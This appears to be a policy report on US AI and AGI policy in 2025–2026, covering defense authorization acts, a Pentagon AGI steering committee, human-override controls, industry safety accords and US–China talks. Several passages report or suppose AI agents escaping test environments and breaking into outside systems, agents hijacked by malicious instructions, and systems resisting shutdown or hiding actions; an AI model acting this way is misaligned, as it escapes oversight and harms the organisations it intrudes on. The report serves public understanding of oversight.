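Congress passed no law in 2025 to create the program. It came closest in July, when its tax and spending law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI and begin "seed efforts" on self-improving models for science and engineering. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or more than $30 billion today. The defense act in December ordered the Pentagon only to plan for AGI.

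When Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, he still called it comparable to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The Energy Department runs the mission, which suits the comparison because the department's 17 national laboratories include Los Alamos, where the wartime project designed the bomb, and Oak Ridge, where it enriched uranium.

The mission is meant to speed up science. Trump told the department to connect its supercomputers, data and automated laboratories in one platform, where researchers could train models on scientific data and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. A chemist looking for a better battery material, for example, could have a model propose thousands of compounds, let a robotic laboratory make the most promising ones, and feed the results back into the model. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least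 20 scientific problems for the platform and 270 days to try to show it working on one.

The Genesis Mission resembles the USCC's proposal in its wartime language, its reliance on private companies and its aim of outcompeting other countries. A month before the order, the Department of Energy had announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, enough in principle to train a very large general model. But the order does not set AGI as a goal, and it includes no multiyear contracts for AI companies, no DX rating and no new money.

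### The commission's later reports

The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists the ten main proposals the commission made in November 2025, a year after it proposed the AGI program. An AGI program is not among them. The top proposal is a new federal body for economic measures against China. One item that covers AI has a classified annex, so the public list may be incomplete.

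A year after recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI, the members now described the race in terms of quantum technology and wanted a "Quantum First" goal by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes their claim, which mentions AI only in parentheses, that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

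The USCC repeated its definition of AGI in a list of key concepts in *Two Loops* (March 2026), but the paper's argument fits poorly with a race to AGI, because it describes a contest that a country could lose even if it reached AGI first. *Two Loops* argues that China may gain an advantage by using free, open models across its factories. The factories produce data that no foreign company has, and the data improve the next models. Controls on the best chips may not stop this, because open models need less compute to use.

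According to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, the November 2026 report has 705 pages and covers, among other topics, the technologies that AI depends on. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC story, says the report found that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips and that the United States still had a significant lead in computing power, mainly because of export controls. Neither account mentions a national program to build AGI.

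## Frontier and general AI in the annual defense authorization acts

In December 2025, Congress used the annual defense authorization act to order the Pentagon to plan for AGI, though it never funded the Manhattan Project for AGI that the U.S.-China commission had proposed. It had used the same kind of law in 2018 to create the National Security Commission on AI. The acts show how legislators' idea of AI changed. Each act is named for a fiscal year, which begins the previous October, and Congress usually finishes the act around December, so the 2026 act became law in 2025.

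| Act for | Became law | New in the text | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | August 2018 | A definition of AI | 238(g) |
| 2021 | January 2021 | A second definition; a committee on emerging technology | 5002; 236 |
| 2022 | December 2021 | Goals for AI "readiness" | 226 |
| 2024 | December 2023 | "Foundational" models; generative AI | 1542; 1543 |
| 2025 | December 2024 | A plan for the computing power that AI needs | 1532 |
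| 2026 | December 2025 | AGI, frontier models and agents | 1535 |

### Two definitions of AI

In section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, Congress listed five kinds of AI. The first is a system that works in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from data. The others are systems that do tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a human, techniques such as machine learning that approximate a mental task, and systems designed to act rationally. A system has to fit only one of these descriptions, so the list would cover both a program that plans delivery routes and a machine that outperformed every living scientist.

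In the same section, Congress told the Pentagon to adopt its own definition of AI within a year, so the drafters may not have expected theirs to last. But Congress reused its original definition seven years later in section 1535, which covers AGI, according to the text in AGORA. The generals who must plan for AGI therefore have a legal definition of AI that includes route planners, but no legal definition of AGI.

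The second definition comes from the act for 2021. Federal documents now use it to define "super intelligence". Like the first, it doesn't distinguish ordinary software from AGI.

### The commission's advice becomes law

The act for 2021 became law on January 1, 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. The commissioners did not approve their final report until two months later, but they had been sending Congress recommendations in batches, so legislators could act on the earlier ones. Besides ordering the task force on shared computing power for researchers, the act authorized subsidies for chip factories, which Congress funded in 2022. Section 808 let the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sign up to $75 million in new contracts a year, so that the center could buy software without going through another office. Section 235 required the Pentagon to assess whether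 it had enough experts to judge if the AI it bought had been developed responsibly.

Section 236 is the closest precedent for the later committee on AGI. The commissioners wanted a committee on emerging technology led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They thought only people of this rank could make the armed services change their budgets. In Section 236, Congress allowed the defense secretary to set up such a committee but did not require it, and left out the intelligence official. In their final report, the commissioners again asked for that official to be a co-chair.

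The defense authorization act for 2022 took up the National Security Commission on AI's goal of an AI-ready military. Section 226 required the Pentagon to review where it could use AI and set measurable goals for doing so, and section 228 provided courses on new technology for generals and senior civilians. The act for 2023 directed the White House budget office to consider the commission's published practices for responsible AI when it wrote guidance for federal agencies. That act became law three weeks after ChatGPT's release, too soon to reflect it.

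Congress mostly adopted the recommendations that changed who reported to whom, who could sign contracts and what officials had to study. These cost little and needed approval from few committees. The commission's more expensive ideas, such as the academy for government technologists, did not become law through the defense authorization acts.

### Language models enter the acts

The vocabulary had changed a year later, in the act for 2024. In section 1542, Congress told the CDAO to develop a bug bounty program that would pay outsiders for finding flaws in the "foundational" models the department was adopting. The act's definition is close to the Stanford researchers' definition of a foundation model. Section 1543 set up a prize competition for tools that detect or label AI-generated material, and section 1545 required a study of the weaknesses of military AI.

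The commissioners had also worried about opponents fooling military software. But image-recognition software usually did one kind of task, so a flaw would affect only that kind of task. If thousands of offices use one language model, an attacker who finds a way to manipulate it can try the same method on all of them.

In section 1532 of the act for 2025, Congress treated computing power as a military need and ordered a plan for it. The act's intelligence provisions required the National Security Agency (NSA) to have an AI Security Center. In section 1638, Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The commissioners had wanted a public declaration that only humans can authorize the use of these weapons. A policy set in law is harder to withdraw than a president's declaration,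 although the law contains no penalty for ignoring the policy.

Congress was also watching autonomous weapons more closely. The Pentagon's rules for them, Directive 3000.09, require that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Basumallik and colleagues describe, the act for 2024 required a briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 required annual reports on the weapons approved under it. Section 1061 of the act for 2026 added written notice whenever the department waives the directive's review process. Under that process, senior officials must approve a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The department does not have to send another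 notice if it extends the waiver, so a temporary exception could continue for years without Congress hearing of it again.

### From a committee on AGI to a committee on AI futures

In 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, who had worked with Majority Leader Schumer on AI two years earlier, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. According to Congress Docket's summary of his bill, S. 2604, the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would lead the committee, and the defense secretary would have to set it up by 1 April 2026. The compromise defense bill that House and Senate negotiators published that December kept the same chairs and deadline but called the body the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

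The negotiators' reason for the new name is not clear. They may have wanted to avoid a disputed term, or to let the members study advanced AI that falls short of AGI. AGI is still part of the committee's work, since the phrase appears four times in its duties. Dropping the definition of AGI that was in an earlier version of the bill probably mattered more than the new name, because the members can now choose a definition that suits the conclusions they want to reach.

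The law names 13 officials as members: the two chairs; the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; four under secretaries; and the head of the CDAO. The under secretary for policy is not among them, although the committee's first duty is to write a policy and this official helps approve autonomous weapons. The defense secretary can add representatives of other offices.

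These people control budgets and troops, so they could act on what they learn. They also have very little time, and only the CDAO's head works mainly on AI. The law does not call for outside scientists or anyone from the companies that build frontier models.

### The committee's six duties

Congress gave the committee six jobs:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, and for reducing their risks.
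2. Analyze forecasts of the models and technologies that could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Study how putting advanced or general-purpose AI into military networks would affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with safeguards, an estimate of the money and people needed, and measurable goals.
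6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

The scope of the first duty depends on what "existing" means. If it means existing at any given moment, the policy could never apply to a system the department owns, because that system would already exist. If it means existing when the law passed, the policy covers every stronger model released since December 2025. The second reading makes more sense, since officials would then have rules ready when they need them.

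For the second duty, Congress listed technologies to study, including frontier models, agents, "world models" (which predict how their surroundings will change), cognitive science, and chips designed to work somewhat like nerve cells. In 2021, the commissioners had also described several possible routes to more general AI, but they did not ask anyone in government to keep track of them. The committee must consider several time horizons, so its members can start planning without agreeing on a date for AGI.

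Three of the duties continue the commission's agenda. The third and sixth concern rivalry with adversaries, and the fifth concerns adoption. The new element is the requirement to write rules for a system before anyone has built it.

### Human override

The fifth duty includes assessing people's ability to override AI through "technical, policy, or other operational controls". If an AI agent planned fuel deliveries for a brigade, a technical control might be a switch that disconnects the agent from the ordering system. A policy control might be a rule that a named officer must approve any change of route. An operational control might be having a few soldiers practice planning deliveries by hand, so that the brigade can still move after someone turns off the agent.

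The third kind of control is easily lost. If the agent works well for two years, the brigade may assign those soldiers to something else, and its commander will then hesitate to use the switch even when the agent seems to be making mistakes.

Congress asked only for an assessment of these controls, so the department could report that they were poor and still meet its obligation. The safeguards on human decision-making also apply only "to the extent practical". That qualifier allows for defenses against attacks too fast for people to approve each shot, but officials could also use it to excuse weaker controls when there is more time.

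The text also does not mention alignment or loss of control. The safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by people. A study of overrides could lead the members to ask whether a capable system might resist being turned off or hide what it was doing, and the duty to reduce risks is broad enough to include this. But they could also treat an override as a matter of manual controls and approval procedures, as the Pentagon did in 2020 when it adopted the principle that people must be able to deactivate its AI.

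### Whether the committee has met

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that Hegseth had set up the committee by the April deadline or that it had met. No announcement seems to have followed by early December. The department may still have met the deadline, because Congress did not require it to announce the committee's creation or meetings. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on his plans for the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

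The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, and the department must publish the unclassified part. That part may give the public its first detailed account of what the Pentagon's leaders think AGI is and what they would do about it. The findings on adversaries will probably go in the annex. The policy and the plans for human control have less reason to be secret, so the published part should show whether the committee's members thought seriously about them.

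The committee has to meet at least once every three months. Even if it started on time, that minimum would mean only three or four meetings before its report is due. It also has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members may send subordinates, who could write a report that meets the legal requirements but postpones the hardest disagreements. They also note that similar committees have sometimes pushed the Pentagon to act, for example on autonomous systems.

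The committee ends on 31 December 2027. Its members will have eleven months after the report to revise their policy and distribute it throughout the department, but Congress assigned them no task for that period. Legislators who want to know what the committee does in those months will have to ask for briefings or hearings.

### Assessing the models already in use

Section 1533 concerns AI the department already uses. Congress ordered a team led by the CDAO to write a common framework for assessing models, with standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Riskier uses require stricter assessments. For example, a model would get a stricter check before helping choose targets than before drafting press releases.

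The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until January 2028, two years after the law passed, to assess its major systems. Other orders set shorter deadlines. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and Trump's 120-day deadline for revising buying procedures fell almost eight months before the framework is due. The department may buy several generations of models before it has a common way to judge them.

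A "major" system is one with at least 500 users in the department each year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. These limits are practical because nobody can fully assess every experiment, but the number of users is a poor guide to danger. For example, the department would have to assess a chatbot that 3,000 clerks use to look up leave rules, but it is unclear what rules would apply to an agent that 40 officers use to plan cyberattacks. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people.

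Congress made this team easier to supervise than the committee on AGI by requiring the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone. The first milestone is the team's creation, which was due by 1 June 2026.

### Protecting advanced AI from theft

Section 6601, in the intelligence part of the act, covers AI built by others. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile countries, and to identify weak points in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain.

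The section resembles the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which members of the House committee on China introduced in June 2025. That bill covered AI systems so capable that their theft would gravely threaten the country, such as models that match or exceed human experts in cyberattacks, in knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons, or in improving themselves. It directed the NSA to identify which parts of such a system would most help a thief and what level of security would require the government to become heavily involved in building it. The NSA was also to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government facility. RAND's study of model weights had raised a similar question a year earlier.

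Section 6601 is the act's most direct response to the danger of spies stealing model weights. But its guidance does not bind companies, and protection that can stop a foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows down researchers.

Section 1513 could have more force because it works through contracts. Congress told the Pentagon to write security standards for AI, covering dangers such as disloyal employees and poisoned training data, and to apply them to its contractors. A frontier company would have to accept them to get the Pentagon's business. The department also has to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI down. Hegseth put speed first in his January 2026 memo, so he may give any slowdown a lot of weight.

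### Adoption and advanced AI in numbers

The Congressional Research Service's list of selected cyber and AI provisions in the act for 2026 includes 14 sections that deal with AI. The rule on autonomous weapons waivers brings the total to 15, out of the nearly two dozen that Basumallik and colleagues counted. Sorted by their main purpose, they look like this:

| Main purpose | Sections | Number |
|---|---|---|
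| Helping agencies use AI | 1531, 1534, 1542, 5301, 6602 | 5 |
| Testing, securing and overseeing the AI they use | 1061, 1512, 1513, 1515, 1533, 6603 | 6 |
| Keeping out AI from China and other hostile countries | 1532, 6604 | 2 |
| Preparing for or protecting the most advanced AI | 1535, 6601 | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 sections are about AI that agencies already use or are about to buy. Section 1534, for example, sets up a task force on "sandboxes", closed computing environments where employees can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Section 6602 directs the intelligence agencies to look for AI systems that one agency has and others could reuse. Another section, omitted from the table because it is not specifically about AI, sets time limits for the cloud software security approvals that had delayed the early language model projects.

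Sections 1513 and 1533 could instead go in the last row because they will also apply to frontier models. Moving both would raise that row's total to four, which is still a small share. The committee on AGI has the shortest term of the new bodies. It ends two years after the act became law, while the sandbox task force runs until January 2030 and the model assessment team until the end of that year.

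Congress kept the old agenda and added a small amount of planning for AGI. This was a reasonable way to begin, since people disagreed about what AGI is and when it will arrive. It was also politically easy, because no company had a reason to oppose a committee of generals. By contrast, Congress left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have restricted chip sales and which Nvidia opposed.

### The act for 2027

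The House Armed Services Committee published its draft of the next act on 26 May 2026. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes two AI proposals from one of the committee's subcommittees. One would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The other would create a framework for quickly approving and deploying new models on the department's AI platforms.

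Without the incident program, if an agent deleted maintenance records at one air base, the staff there might repair the damage and tell nobody, and another base using the same model would have no warning. The program would cover development and testing as well as daily use, so engineers might also have to report a model that behaved deceptively in a trial. The faster approvals would make the program more necessary because models would reach users with less testing. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina also offered an amendment on preparing for AGI, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

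The committee approved the bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, with support from several Democrats, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The bill had lost most of that support by the time the full House passed it on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports a vote of 219 to 206, with only six Democrats in favor, while Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reports 216 to 212.

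The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own text on 12 June by 18 votes to 9. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported that the text would require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and allow the Pentagon to create a separate command for autonomous systems. These proposals also concern adopting AI, but the technology has moved from the chatbots of 2023 to agents that act by themselves.

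The two chambers also differ on autonomous weapons. The House committee would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commander authorized, supervised or could stop an attack. The senators wrote much of the policy into the bill. The dispute with Anthropic had shown that a department directive is a weak guarantee, because the department can rewrite or waive it. A law would be firmer but could quickly become outdated, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules might expire after a year or two. The difference between the chambers fits a wider pattern in the two bills. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more inclined to impose conditions. The senators, for example, wanted to restrict some officials' travel until they met their goals.

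The Senate did not debate its bill that summer. On 14 July a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the size of the budget. In November they won control of both chambers, starting in January, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. By early December, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), some lawmakers feared that Congress might fail to pass a defense act for the first time in decades.

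On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step that would let the Senate combine the defense act with a bill to keep the government open. He said negotiators had brought the act into a form that could pass, and that the text might come out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). That day, negotiators had still not settled which of the AI proposals to keep. The bill could also be used for another attempt to override state AI laws, after negotiators dropped such an override from the act for 2026.

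If the act fails, the committee on AGI will continue, because its authority comes from the previous year's law. The incident program would have to be introduced again, because unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets on 3 January. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due four weeks later. It will go to defense committees with new leaders, whose party has promised close oversight of the department's contracts and investments.

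## From the 2025 AI Action Plan to the 2026 order on "super intelligence"

The AI Action Plan, the White House's main AI policy, did not mention AGI when it was released in July 2025. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the plan's aims as faster innovation, more domestic infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan makes recommendations to federal agencies, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it as applying mainly to the government, not to companies.

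The 2025 AI Action Plan argued that slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, was keeping the country from benefiting from AI. It blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. It called for agencies to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit, and for the Pentagon to list the work it could automate. Much of this was similar to the commission's 2021 report.

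The 2025 AI Action Plan also described frontier models as a possible danger. It said the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and asked the Commerce Department to test for this with developers. It also said that the inner workings of these models are poorly understood, and recommended research on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. This research was needed because the armed forces cannot easily rely on an unpredictable model when lives are at stake. The National Security Commission on AI had justified safety research in much the same way.

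CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary published a week later, welcomed the omission of the term "AGI". It argued that AGI has no clear definition and that the country lacked careful, evidence-based plans for deploying AI. It added that talk of imminent AGI brings the laboratories more users, data and revenue. The point about definitions is good because officials can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without deciding whether it counts as AGI. But tests of current models do not prepare an agency for systems that could do most of its work.

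### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the plan came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center continued the institute's voluntary tests for dangerous abilities, and Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models and protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

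That September the center published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The finding was useful to security officials and to American companies competing with DeepSeek.

The center gained access to more American models after "safety" was dropped from its name. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to share early versions of their models for testing before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

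### Early access and export controls

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in which he asked developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse. Its policy statement, as published in the Federal Register, is about working with companies, hardening computer systems and protecting American inventions from theft.

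PPC Land (2026) described the order as a "full circle" because Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules seventeen months earlier. This is only partly right. Trump's review is voluntary, unlike Biden's rules, but it asks for the models themselves, which Biden's order did not. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order.

Later that month the government went beyond requests and put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took the models off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again, according to Forlini (2026). Officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. In August the White House discussed with several companies a framework for evaluating models but would not publish it, so outsiders could not judge what the government was testing for.

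### Escaped agents and calls to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached outside organizations during tests.

On 1 September OpenAI rated its own new model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities.

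On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

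### The order of 29 September

Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives agencies one immediate task, which is to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports and policy documents and on websites. They need not change older documents. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition.

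The order uses the term in two senses. In the text printed by the Hindustan Times, Trump connects it with "today's frontier systems", which in his view do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. For legal purposes, he applies it to everything that existing law calls AI. Kratsios must assess whether a new definition should modify, expand or replace the old one. No proposal seems to have been public by early December, but the order required him only to submit it to the president.

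If "super intelligence" came to mean only frontier systems, agencies would need another name for ordinary AI, because Trump has told them not to acknowledge the old term. If it continues to cover all AI, the government will have no separate official term for systems far beyond human ability. Replacing the legal definition would affect the contract terms, grants and reporting duties that Mondaq says rely on the existing one.

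On the same day, Trump ordered the creation of America.gov, a single website for federal services that runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the two orders emphasize adoption rather than a comprehensive new set of regulations. The 2025 plan also emphasized adoption.

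### What the six companies promised

Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to share its models for testing, did not sign.

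The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
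3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Put a committee of independent directors in charge of overseeing this work and receiving the reports.

The companies will also meet to set standards, and the signers wrote that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

For now, no government body checks whether the companies keep their promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no single government-appointed auditor or testing method. Ordinary companies also hire their own financial auditors, but under accounting rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce. An AI company that dismissed a critical evaluator would break a promise that, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Trump called "morally binding", but it probably wouldn't break any law.

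The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to Biden's White House in July 2023. Its clearest addition is the board committee. The companies' concern has also shifted somewhat. In 2023 they mostly promised to test what people could do with a model, whereas their first promise in 2026 includes preventing models from hacking in ways nobody intended.

### The Super Intelligence Force

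On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon's report on AGI is due.

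The group answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official at the center of the dispute with Anthropic. The group's job is to coordinate departments, which makes it closer to the White House council that the commissioners wanted in 2021 than to the Space Force, which Trump had said would be its model. The Space Force is a military service with its own troops and budget. By early December about half of the group's allotted time had passed, and it does not seem to have published any findings.

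The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own in a memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its duties, which include coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation. The new task force also absorbs the work of an AI task force that the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws.

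### The dialogue with China

The White House announced an agreement with China late on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. American officials said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese foreign ministry still used "AI" in its account, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

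Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for an attack ordered by Washington. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a hotline could help in such a case. The commissioners had worried about similar misunderstandings between autonomous weapons. But this system would belong to a private company, and the American government might not learn of the intrusion before the Chinese government did. A hotline would therefore work only if companies quickly reported incidents to their own government.

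On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. On the same day Trump told other leaders that he opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, saying that the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers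 few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details.

Bessent was more specific, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 Biden-Xi agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute would count as involved. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel was open. The presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

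### Stated reasons and earlier events

The July break-ins, OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Amodei's essay all came before the order, but Trump mentioned none of them in it. He justified the new term by citing the technology's power. He told the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026) reported that he has also called fears about AI "a hoax".

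Clayton's stated reason for the task force was competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. At the signing of the accord, Zuckerberg spoke of giving the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and Amodei said the country could "win safely", according to The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*.

The incidents probably influenced the accord, because its promise about unintended hacking describes what had happened that summer. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators may also have had some influence, since he signed a similar promise 17 days after publishing it. But none of the four layers requires a company to slow down. The order's only link to these events is that it came after them.

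### Did the new word change policy?

| Step in late 2026 | New duty | New body |
|---|---|---|
| Order on terminology | Agencies change their wording; Kratsios proposes a definition | None |
| Industry accord | None in law; voluntary controls and audits | Board committees where companies lacked them |
| Super Intelligence Force | A report within 120 days | The force |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinating cases and priorities | The task force, which absorbs an earlier one |
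| Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office | None | None; the CDAO with a new name |
| Agreement with China | Talks and incident reports, with details unsettled | The dialogue and the planned channel |

Officials do not seem to have announced new money for any of these steps. The only cost Trump assigned in the order on terminology was that of publishing it, which the White House science office must pay.

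Many observers therefore see the new word as branding. The Hindustan Times described it as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) called the change needless and confusing and reported that most publications had refused to adopt it.

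The 2026 order arguably marks a real change. In its opening section, the president stated as policy that the old idea of AI no longer fit frontier systems. He then put an intelligence chief in charge of coordinating the subject and agreed with China to discuss its dangers. The 2025 AI Action Plan had mainly urged agencies to adopt AI faster, with less emphasis on testing frontier models.

The evidence so far better supports the view that "super intelligence" is a rebranding of AI. The government's most forceful action of the year, the export controls on two Anthropic models, came three months before it adopted the term, as did the voluntary review of models before release. The Super Intelligence Force and the dialogue with China could have done the same work under the name "AI".

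This could change if Congress adopts a new definition. Mondaq suggests that Kratsios's proposal could include language overriding state AI laws. If passed, that language could end the duties that California and New York have placed on developers of the largest models, and the federal government has no binding equivalent.

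## What the commission expected and what happened

Trump renamed AI in September 2026, five and a half years after the commission's final report. By then, most of what its members expected could be checked. They were most accurate about chips, cyberattacks and the difficulty of adoption, and least accurate about how fast AI would improve and who would pay for it.

### The pace of general AI

In January 2021, NSCAI said breakthroughs in more general AI were "decades away". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. GPT-3, the most advanced language model the commissioners discussed, could handle tasks that take a person a few seconds. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more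 and warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer.

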